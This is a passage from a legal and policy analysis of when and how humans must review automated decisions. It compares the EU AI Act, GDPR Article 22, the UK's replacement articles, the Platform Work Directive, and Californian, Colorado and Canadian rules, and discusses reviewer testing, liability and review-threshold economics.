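| Draft EU standard on human oversight | None until adopted | Requirements and guidance, mainly for providers | None in the published summary |
| EDPS report, 2025 | Advice | Audits, samples and simulated anomalies | None |
| EDPS checklist, 2026 | Voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions | Error detection rate, override frequency, accuracy and speed on planted anomalies | None |
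| AESIA guide, 2025 | Not binding | Deliberate errors in test environments | None |

The description of the draft standard comes from a public summary, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the final standard may be more specific. So far, none of these documents requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch a particular share of errors, or reduce errors at all.

The EDPS checklist comes closest, proposing that organisations measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions, report the figures to management and periodically test how well reviewers decide without the system. But the EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool, so an institution could not fail it, even with a detection rate of 10 per cent. Similarly, AESIA's list of technical documents includes a manual for the forced error mode but not the reviewers' results, so a provider and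 a deployer could complete the file without stating how many errors reviewers caught.

Override frequency, one of the suggested measures, cannot by itself distinguish good review from bad. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a comment on the checklist by the law firm DLA Piper, makes this point about systems with almost no overrides. The 2025 EDPS report cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, but this figure alone does not show whether they reviewed them well. The EDPS concludes that standard ways of measuring oversight are urgently needed.

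### Objections to testing

Testing requires specialists and time. At 12 minutes per file, the bank's 1,100 test cases would take its loan officers 220 hours, and the two senior officers who confirm the outcomes would need another 440. A large bank could easily spare these hours, but a small lender might not be able to. Langer, Lazar and Baum fear that such burdens and legal uncertainty could keep small businesses from using AI. Lenders that use the same product could prepare the test cases together, ideally with the provider's help, and each would then only have to run them with its own staff.

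Sharing the results as well would be riskier, because a detection rate from one bank may not hold at another with different training, software or time per case. Langer, Lazar and Baum therefore look to analyses that combine many studies. These can show which kinds of explanation or working arrangement tend to help, but not whether a particular bank's officers are too busy to use them. Each bank would still need its own short test, especially after a major update or a change of staff.

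A deeper problem is that people may not agree on the right answer. A bank can test whether officers notice a misread salary by planting one. It cannot do the same with an "unfair refusal" because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note, common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The bank could still plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and see whether officers treat them alike, but this would test only one definition of fairness.

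Sometimes a right answer exists but nobody knows it. The EDPS suggests that two people judge high-stakes cases independently and that organisations record how often they disagree. On a yes-or-no question with a right answer, each disagreement means one of them is wrong. If they disagree in 10 per cent of cases, their average error rate is at least 5 per cent. Agreement proves much less, because both may have followed the same wrong recommendation.

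Reviewers' behaviour also changes as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design for studying such changes in people who receive an algorithm's advice. Some participants always have the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Researchers can then separate the effect of first using the algorithm from the effect of getting used to it. If the advice at first prevents four errors per 100 decisions, but habit later adds three errors, the lasting benefit is one fewer error per 100 decisions. Researchers can also check whether people who stop receiving the advice lost skills while they were using it.

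A common alternative is to switch the algorithm's advice on and off at random from case to case, as in the Dane County bail trial. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a misleading result, because experience with the algorithm may affect decisions made without it. An earlier analysis of the bail data found no sign of such an effect but may have had too few cases to detect one. Wang and Baiocchi's own design assumes that the algorithm does not change during the trial, but many commercial systems change over time.

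A single certificate would therefore soon be out of date. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of whether human control works. The bank could plant two errors a week, or about 100 a year. That would be cheaper than repeated large studies and more likely to reveal a gradual decline, although a sudden one could go unnoticed for months.

Planting errors in single cases also tests only part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct outputs as they arrive, people who watch for faults across many cases, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A loan officer may catch most misread salaries while nobody notices that the system has begun to refuse more applicants from one town. To test whether anyone would notice, the bank would have to simulate a change in the pattern of recommendations across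 many applications.

### Liability in place of tests

Lawmakers could leave testing to the organisations and make them pay for harm that their reviewers fail to prevent. A bank that expected to pay for every wrongful refusal would have a reason to test how well its officers prevented them. The economic reasoning, according to an abstract on the website Private Law Theory, is that safety regulation alone may not give everyone enough incentive to take precautions, so liability may have to complement it.

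That incentive works only if injured people can win their cases. *AI Liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2023) explains that in the EU they typically have to show that they suffered harm, that the other side was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. A refused applicant may not know that the system made a mistake, let alone that a careful officer would have noticed it. If only one wrongful refusal in 20 leads to compensation, the bank pays for 5 per cent of the harm and has little reason to prevent the rest.

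Larger payments could make up for the difficulty of proving a failure. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* analyses contracts in which a provider promises to pay if its service fails. If a customer can lose *v* and has a probability *θ* of proving the failure, the promised payment must be at least *v*/*θ* to cover the loss on average. For a loss of €2,000 and a probability of one in 20, that is €40,000. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss, and the provider may not have the money. A refused loan applicant also usually has no such contract.

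Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an analysis of Spanish and French law in which poor oversight leads to liability only if the injured person shows that it made a relevant difference. Sometimes showing the loss of a chance may be enough. Suppose tests found that officers with adequate time catch 80 per cent of a certain kind of error, and that a bank's overworked officers catch 30 per cent. An applicant harmed by such an error could then argue that the workload had reduced the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points. Without such tests, a court would have to guess how much difference the workload made.

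Liability can also fall on the reviewer. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, calls such a reviewer a "liability sponge", a concept much like Elish's moral crumple zone. Silva Urdaneta wants courts to ask who controlled the conditions that mattered. That might be the manager who set the workload or the provider who designed the screen. Measured results would also help assign liability, because if nearly all officers miss the same error under the same conditions, it makes little sense to blame the one who happened to receive the case.

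But the threat of a lawsuit may also discourage an organisation from testing. If a bank finds that its reviewers catch only 30 per cent of errors and carries on anyway, that result is evidence against it. A bank that never tested its reviewers can say it had no reason to suspect a problem. Liability would remove that advantage only if courts treated failure to test as a fault in itself. Silva Urdaneta thinks that Articles 14 and 26 may help define how careful an organisation has to be, but neither article mentions testing the reviewers.

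## Laws that fix the trigger themselves

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but for most systems it doesn't specify which decisions they must take part in. Other laws do specify this. Some apply when a machine makes a decision alone or strongly influences it, and others when a decision has a certain effect, such as ending someone's job. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to determine when people must be involved.

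### "Solely automated" decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if that decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a typical case. An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and have someone at the organisation intervene.

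Data protection authorities enforce the article and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The person affected can also go to court.

As Green pointed out, an organisation can try to avoid such a rule by adding someone who approves everything. If a lender succeeded, applicants would also lose the right the article gives them to contest a refusal. The EU's data protection authorities therefore say in their guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

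In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to banks. An applicant who had been unable to get a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

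The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Other cases will be less clear, because decisions can often match a recommendation the decision-maker never saw, as in the Dane County bail trial. To establish that a bank draws strongly on a score, a court would ideally know how the bank would have decided without it.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the quality of Uber's human review. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that specialised staff looked into such cases and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had. The ruling required Uber to prove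 that the review was real, and having two reviewers was not enough.

In a later case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, after a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software blocked accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and permanently when a driver's ratings stayed low. The authority found no human involvement in these decisions, so it did not have to judge whether a review was good enough. It also found that Uber had not told drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in them.

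Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, concludes that Article 22 binds whichever organisation decides about the person, regardless of who built the software. That is right for a company like Uber, which built the software and made the decisions. But after the SCHUFA judgment, a supplier whose score largely determines the outcome may also be making the decision. Hennis also suggests that reviewers should override the system often enough to prove that they can. Frequent overrides would be weak proof, because careless reviewers can produce them too.

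### The British replacement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The statute now states a test that European courts and regulators had to read into the word "solely". Anyone who applies the test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

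The old article prohibited significant decisions of this kind, with exceptions, while the new ones generally allow them and keep a stricter regime mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must inform the person and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In most cases, then, a reviewer gets involved when the affected person asks for one. Under these articles alone, DWP could let its model refuse benefit advances without an employee's involvement, provided that it used no sensitive data and offered claimants these safeguards.

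Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, points out that human review determines whether the law treats a decision as solely automated, and is also something an organisation may have to provide. A council that properly reviews every case before deciding it therefore has no duty under these articles to offer another review afterwards. If the first review was only a formality and the council used it to refuse a second, residents would get no proper review at all.

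Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, thinks the change has "decimated" people's protections against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reports. That seems too strong for people who know about the decision and are willing to complain, because they can still insist on a human reviewer, but it is closer to the truth for everyone else.

Organisations may not realise that the rules apply to them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it or knowing which safeguards they owed applicants. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem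 is, but applicants will struggle to use a right that the employer doesn't know it has to offer.

Article 22D also lets ministers change the test by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that treat certain kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to rule out two-second approvals, or to declare that a quick look at a score is enough.

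Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took the stricter view in a report of 14 September 2026. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee held that a person's mere presence is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

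The committee's standard is demanding. Hiding the output until the reviewer has decided would guarantee an independent first view, but the heart sound experiment showed that the reviewer's final view might still not be independent. The committee also recommended a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. The government has not turned these proposals into law.

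### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 is stricter than the rest of the article. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. It does not cover passport gates that only check whether travellers match their own passports. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, and national market surveillance authorities will enforce it.

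The face recognition study gives a rough idea of how much a second reviewer would help. Its volunteers missed 21 per cent of the most convincing false matches. If two reviewers judged independently and both had to confirm a match, they would wrongly confirm about 4 per cent of these (0.21 × 0.21). But they would also confirm only about 44 per cent of genuine matches, because each volunteer rejected a third of those. The real rate of wrongly confirmed matches is probably higher than 4 per cent, because faces that look alike to one reviewer tend to look alike to another.

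The word "separately" seems to rule out a colleague who merely countersigns, but the text does not forbid the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer. An inspector can easily check that two trained people logged a confirmation, but it is harder to establish whether both compared the faces, as Uber's two-person reviews showed.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these uses, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A shop that wants to exclude a known thief would need two people, but a police force might need only one if a law provides for the exception. Article 26(10) still prohibits police who search recorded footage from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Applying the word "solely" again requires telling a real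 review from a token one, which is difficult.

### Suspending and dismissing platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive avoids this difficulty for the decisions that hurt workers most. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the contract or account of someone who works through a digital platform, and any decision that does equivalent harm. Because the trigger is the effect on the worker, a delivery company cannot escape the rule by arguing that its process was only partly automated. Uber's automatic fraud blocks between 2018 and 2022 would have broken this rule, even those that lasted only a few days.

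Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. If a country misses this deadline, a driver generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

Article 10(5) does not specify how the person must decide. A manager who approves a list of 200 suspensions in one click has arguably taken 200 decisions. Related duties make this riskier for the platform, which must give each worker written reasons by the day the suspension or dismissal takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the manager never looked at the individual case, the platform will struggle to write reasons that hold up on review.

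The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these reviewers for overriding decisions. The AI Act has no explicit protection of this kind.

Platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect their workers at least every two years, and must involve the workers' representatives. They must give the results to the representatives, and to national authorities on request. Data protection authorities supervise these provisions as far as they concern personal data. This law comes closest of those discussed here to requiring evidence about outcomes, but a platform could still comply with a general report, without counting mistaken suspensions.

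### California's "solely" and "primarily"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes two triggers. Employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as work product, personnel records or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

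Corroboration is more specific than oversight because the reviewer has to find something that supports the score. SmarterArticles raises the concern that reviewers will check the machine's work against its own data. Its example is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore with about 2,500 full-time staff, where the company dismissed roughly 300 workers for inefficiency in just over a year. A lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that its system generated such dismissals automatically, while the company said that supervisors could override them. If a reviewer there had confirmed a worker's idle time using a personnel file that held the same scanner data, the file would have added no new evidence. A colleague might have explained that the conveyor belt had broken down.

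The word "primarily" creates another gap. After the decision, workers receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output. But an employer that considers its reliance secondary sends no notice, so the worker has little reason to suspect that a system was involved. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Workers cannot sue under SB 947, and only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

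Separate Californian privacy regulations apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. They cover significant decisions about matters such as credit, housing and employment, if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means a decision made without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

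These rules apply only to a business that fails the test. It must give notice and generally let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. There is an exception for some tools that assess job applicants' ability to perform. The test covers the right conditions, but each business initially judges for itself whether it passes, and a reviewer can meet every condition and still miss the errors.

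### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's trigger is much wider. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, duties arise when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance or public benefits. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. It also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so a tool like DWP's would probably fall outside it, although the European Commission treats such fraud flags as high-risk.

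A rejected applicant cannot observe how the employer used a score, although the employer can. Rule 6.2, which Colorado's Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026, eases this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Under its central terms, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rule presumes that a system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed that output before or during the decision.

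The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. It matters whether that person independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, while a manager who simply hires the first name on a ranked list cannot.

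The time requirement improves on the AI Act, whose deployer duties do not mention time. Staney also quotes a less convincing kind of evidence, which is that an employer may show it made a decision inconsistent with the output. This helps to show that the output did not determine that particular decision, but it does not show that the override was right. A company could also build up a record of independence by departing from the score in low-stakes cases.

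The Colorado Department of Law's earlier *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards in August for rebutting the presumption. Under the first, employers could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The second focused on whether the decision-maker had analysed enough other information and had the authority and understanding to decide on it. The evidence described in the adopted version, as Staney quotes it, is closer to the second. A recorded first judgment would have been easier to verify, since timestamps can show whether it came before the reviewer saw the output, though not whether the reviewer stood by it.

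If the presumption stands and the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain what part the system played. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required the explanation to cover the role of any human reviewers too. In one example, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score carried the same weight as the interviewers' scores.

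The applicant can then request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not default to the system's output. The adopted rules bar AI from assisting in this review. The employer has to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. An applicant who learns of the system on day 30 and asks at once might therefore wait until day 75, when the job may well be filled.

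The statute also requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives employers an argument for refusing it. As in Britain, a good review before the decision removes the right to one afterwards. An employer that rebuts the presumption owes the applicant neither the explanation nor the later review, even if the manager reviewed the case carefully and still made a mistake.

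Business groups object that Colorado's threshold is too low. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, contrasts it with California's and wanted the opposite presumption for general-purpose tools where a person keeps full authority to decide. For many employers the difference may be smaller than CCIA suggests. If a recruiter sees a score, reads the full application and is free to disagree, California's privacy rules don't cover the decision, and much the same facts would probably rebut Colorado's presumption. The main difference is that in Colorado the employer has to be able to prove those facts.

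Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. The Attorney General plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this wording is too vague for businesses to plan around. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026. A court order has suspended enforcement of the current law until two weeks after the judge rules.

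### Insurance denials that only a clinician may issue

Health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. Washington State's SB 5395 also reserves insurance denials to clinicians. The trigger for human review in these laws is a refusal by the insurer, so an AI system can approve treatment on its own. Reviewers can therefore spend their time on cases where a mistake would leave a patient without care.

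The Californian clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The state's insurance regulators can inspect the tool and the insurer's records. Patients can challenge a denial through an independent medical review, in which outside doctors re-examine the case. None of the other laws described here gives affected people a second opinion from outside experts.

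A licensed doctor may still pay little attention to a case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials of more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 would forbid this for decisions on medical necessity, because nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a doctor who spent 60 seconds on each file would be much harder to catch.

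### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use a system to take or support administrative decisions. Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire on matters such as whom the decisions affect and how easily someone could reverse them. The answers earn points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the system's level, from I to IV, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a person must take the final decision at levels III and IV.

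The trigger therefore depends on an assessment of the whole system, not of the individual case. A routine application gets a human decision if the system is at level III, while an unusual and difficult one may not if the system is at level II.

Safeguards can lower the level. The questionnaire also awards points for measures such as consultation and data testing, and a department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points can deduct 15 per cent from its impact score. A system that scores 58 per cent, for example, is at level III, where a person must decide. The deduction brings its score below 50 per cent, so the system may decide alone, although the decisions matter just as much to the people concerned. This makes sense if the safeguards prevent more errors than a reviewer would, which is an assumption built into the formula.

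The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it influences whether it will need reviewers. It must publish the results, which lets journalists and researchers question the answers. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees the directive, but the directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, so a department that breaks it faces administrative consequences rather than fines. At levels III and IV, an official could satisfy the final-decision rule by adopting every recommendation.

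### The triggers compared

| Law | What brings a person in | What the organisation must be able to show | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision that would otherwise be solely automated | A real review by someone able to change the result, or an exception with its safeguards | Data protection authorities, courts |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Mostly a request after a solely automated decision | Notice and a working route to human intervention | ICO, courts |
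| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A remote biometric match | Separate confirmation by two qualified people | Market surveillance authorities |
| Platform Work Directive | Suspension, dismissal or similar harm | A human decision, written reasons, regular evaluations | National authorities, courts, workers' representatives |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on a system | Information that corroborates the output | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |
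| Colorado SB26-189 | A request after a harmful decision that an output influenced | A meaningful review, or evidence that the output had no material influence | Attorney General |
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on medical grounds | A licensed clinician's decision on the individual case | Insurance regulators, independent medical reviewers |
| Canada's directive | An assessed impact level of III or IV | A published assessment and a human final decision | Treasury Board Secretariat, the public |

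Triggers based on the outcome are the hardest to dispute, because it is clear whether an account has been closed or a treatment refused. Triggers worded with "solely", "primarily" or "materially" require someone to establish how much a machine contributed to a human decision, and usually only the organisation has the evidence. Colorado's presumption and the Amsterdam ruling reduce the organisation's advantage by making it produce that evidence.

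An outcome-based trigger has a different weakness, because it guarantees that a person acts but sets few requirements for the quality of what they do. Colorado's evidence rule and California's corroboration duty are more specific, because they cover what the reviewer knew besides the output. Such information seems to have helped the child welfare workers, but not most of the bail judges. None of these laws sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to measure one.

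### Whether any of them has changed outcomes

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these laws reduces the number of wrong decisions. For most of them it is too early, because Article 14(5), SB 947 and Colorado's law do not yet apply, and the deadline for the Platform Work Directive passed only days ago. But there has been time to study Article 22, which has applied for more than eight years, and Canada's directive, which dates from 2019.

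The Dutch authority says Uber's violations have stopped, and Uber says people now take part in its decisions. If so, the company added people to a process that had none, though the law may not have been its only reason. These statements do not show whether fewer honest drivers lose their accounts, because published reports on the case do not include the number of mistaken blocks before or after the change.

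Albright's work on Kentucky's bail reform shows that better evidence is possible. For SB 1120, researchers could compare the share of challenged denials that independent medical reviewers overturned before and after January 2025, ideally alongside the same figures from a state without such a law. A fall in that share would suggest that insurers' clinicians had become more careful, unless patients had also changed which denials they challenged.

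If some countries transpose the Platform Work Directive late, researchers may also be able to compare a platform's suspensions there with its suspensions in neighbouring countries that already apply the rules. They would need to know how many suspended workers the platform later reinstated and why, but the directive does not require it to publish this.

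## Who should set the trigger

Article 14 of the AI Act fixes a trigger for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. For the others, paragraph 3 requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. A company that sells credit-scoring software could specify that a loan officer must approve every refusal, review only doubtful ones, or read a monthly summary, as long as it can argue that the arrangement suits the risks. Whether companies should have this much say depends on how technical the choice is.

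### What Article 14(3) leaves open

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asked what people must oversee under the Commission's proposal for the Act, when they must do so and who they must be. Enqvist found gaps and warned against trusting providers too much to supply the infrastructure for oversight.

The final Act is fairly clear on two of these questions. People must be able to oversee the system's operation and its outputs, and the deployer must choose competent, trained people with the authority to intervene. The Act specifies the timing only as "the period in which they are in use", which covers both a loan officer who approves each refusal and a manager who checks a dashboard on Fridays.

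Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also found the proposal unclear about when people must step in, and expected developers and users to have "wide discretion". Under Baum and Laux's later definition, an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision. On that reading, a provider can comply without specifying any case that a person must review.

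*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns paragraph 3 into questions for companies that build or use hiring tools: whether the provider has identified measures proportionate to the risks, whether the measures it leaves to the deployer are feasible and come with instructions, and whether the two companies keep exchanging feedback as new risks emerge. A provider could answer yes to all of these without deciding which applications a recruiter has to open.

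The Commission had earlier considered more specific arrangements. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes four examples from the Commission's 2020 White Paper: a person could validate each output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system and intervene in real time, or designers could build in limits at which the system hands the decision to a person. Article 14 does not specify which of these arrangements providers should use.

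The deployer's duties also became looser during drafting. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a leaked draft required providers to specify organisational measures, such as ones that let overseers decline to use the system without fearing the consequences, and required deployers (then called "users") to follow them. The published proposal instead stressed the deployer's discretion. A provider willing to take regulatory risks could therefore write undemanding instructions, and a deployer who followed them would not be liable. The final Act partly closes this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to suitable people.

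### The value judgment in a threshold

Laux gives the example of software that rejects credit card payments. Its developers decide how likely fraud must be before the software rejects a payment. Nobody then judges individual payments, so the human judgment lies in setting the threshold. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also more honest purchases. Laux therefore asks whether developers who set such thresholds are a kind of overseer.

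The same reasoning applies to a threshold that sends cases to a reviewer. Suppose that a review costs *c*, that the reviewer catches a share *H* of the errors they see, and that each missed error causes a loss *L*. If an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, reviewing it prevents an average loss of *p* × *H* × *L*. Leaving false overrides aside, the review is worth its cost when

*p* > *c* / (*H* × *L*)

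A hypothetical online lender uses a system that refuses some loan applications. A staff review costs €5 and catches 60 per cent of wrongful refusals. Each wrongful refusal costs the lender €100 in lost profit and the applicant €5,000, perhaps because the only other loan available has a much higher interest rate. If the lender counts only its own loss, it should review refusals that have more than an 8.3 per cent chance of being wrong. If it counts the applicant's loss instead, the threshold falls to about 0.17 per cent.

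The system and the reviewers are the same in both calculations. The thresholds differ by a factor of 50 because the calculations include different people's losses, and better data about the system would not settle whose losses should be included.

American courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent. Under the Learned Hand formula, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Htin applies this formula to AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The threshold formula also includes the detection rate, *H*. Htin discusses a hospital tool that finds tumours from patterns people can't see. A doctor reviewing its results would have an *H* close to zero, so review would not be worthwhile however often the tool was wrong.

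False overrides raise the threshold. Suppose reviewers also grant loans in 1 per cent of the cases that the system correctly refused, and each of these loans loses €1,000. The threshold then rises from 8.3 to about 21 per cent if we count the lender's loss from a wrongful refusal, and from 0.17 to about 0.5 per cent if we count the applicant's. The rest of the example leaves these mistakes out for simplicity.

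Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applications a year and can sort them by how likely each refusal is to be wrong.

| Refusals | Number | Chance of being wrong | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| Ordinary | 3,500 | 2% | 70 |
| Clear | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 |

Under its own threshold, the lender reviews only the 500 doubtful refusals. This corrects 36 mistakes and leaves the lender €1,100 better off after it pays the reviewers. The ordinary refusals contain more mistakes in total, but reviewing them would cost €17,500 and recover only €4,200 in profit. Reviewing them would also save applicants €210,000, which does not appear in the lender's accounts.

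### The case for the legislature

The lender has a conflict of interest even if everyone who works there is honest, because it pays for each review while applicants bear most of the harm from a missed error. Competition makes this worse, because a lender that also reviewed ordinary refusals would be €13,300 a year worse off than a rival that didn't. A statute that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

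Legislators also have a better claim to decide how much an applicant's loss should count. Some harms, such as the loss of a legal right, have no agreed monetary value, and voters can remove a legislator but not a lender's product manager. Green's proposal that elected bodies approve government algorithms rests on similar reasoning. A legislature may decide that people deserve a hearing before a refusal, however accurate the system is. The formula doesn't cover this, because the only benefit of review it includes is preventing errors.

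A common rule would also treat applicants alike. Without one, two people whose refusals are equally likely to be wrong may be treated differently because they applied to different lenders, and neither can know in advance whether a person will review their case. If a statute requires a person to review every refusal, applicants know what to expect, lenders can plan their staffing and courts have a simpler question. Legislation isn't always that predictable, though, as the late postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties showed.

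Few writers argue directly for statutory triggers, but Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, comes close. Khan surveys American bills and laws on human review and suggests that the strongest protections may come from detailed rules for individual sectors. The survey distinguishes four designs:

- Simple review requires some human participation. A 2025 Virginia law, for instance, calls for "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions.
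- "Worker-in-command" bills give staff control over the tool. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would let healthcare workers override a recommendation if they judged this best for the patient.
- A third group gives more weight to the person's own assessment. A Washington State bill would bar schools from disciplining pupils because of an algorithm's prediction or score unless someone had investigated independently.
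- The fourth group reserves particular tasks for people. An Illinois bill on nursing lists assessments, care plans and decisions on triage, admission, discharge and transfer.

The fourth design sets the clearest trigger, because the task determines when a person must act. The Right to Override Act would let the worker decide when to intervene. Khan warns that the simple designs are easy to satisfy without meaningful oversight. Under some bills, any human review of a document exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI, so even a cursory look is enough.

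When drafting a rule, it also matters whether review comes before or after the decision. An American health insurance statute quoted by Mondaq forbids an adverse decision until a qualified person "conducts a utilization review in which a clinical peer participates". This way, a patient does not have to go without care while waiting for someone to correct a refusal.

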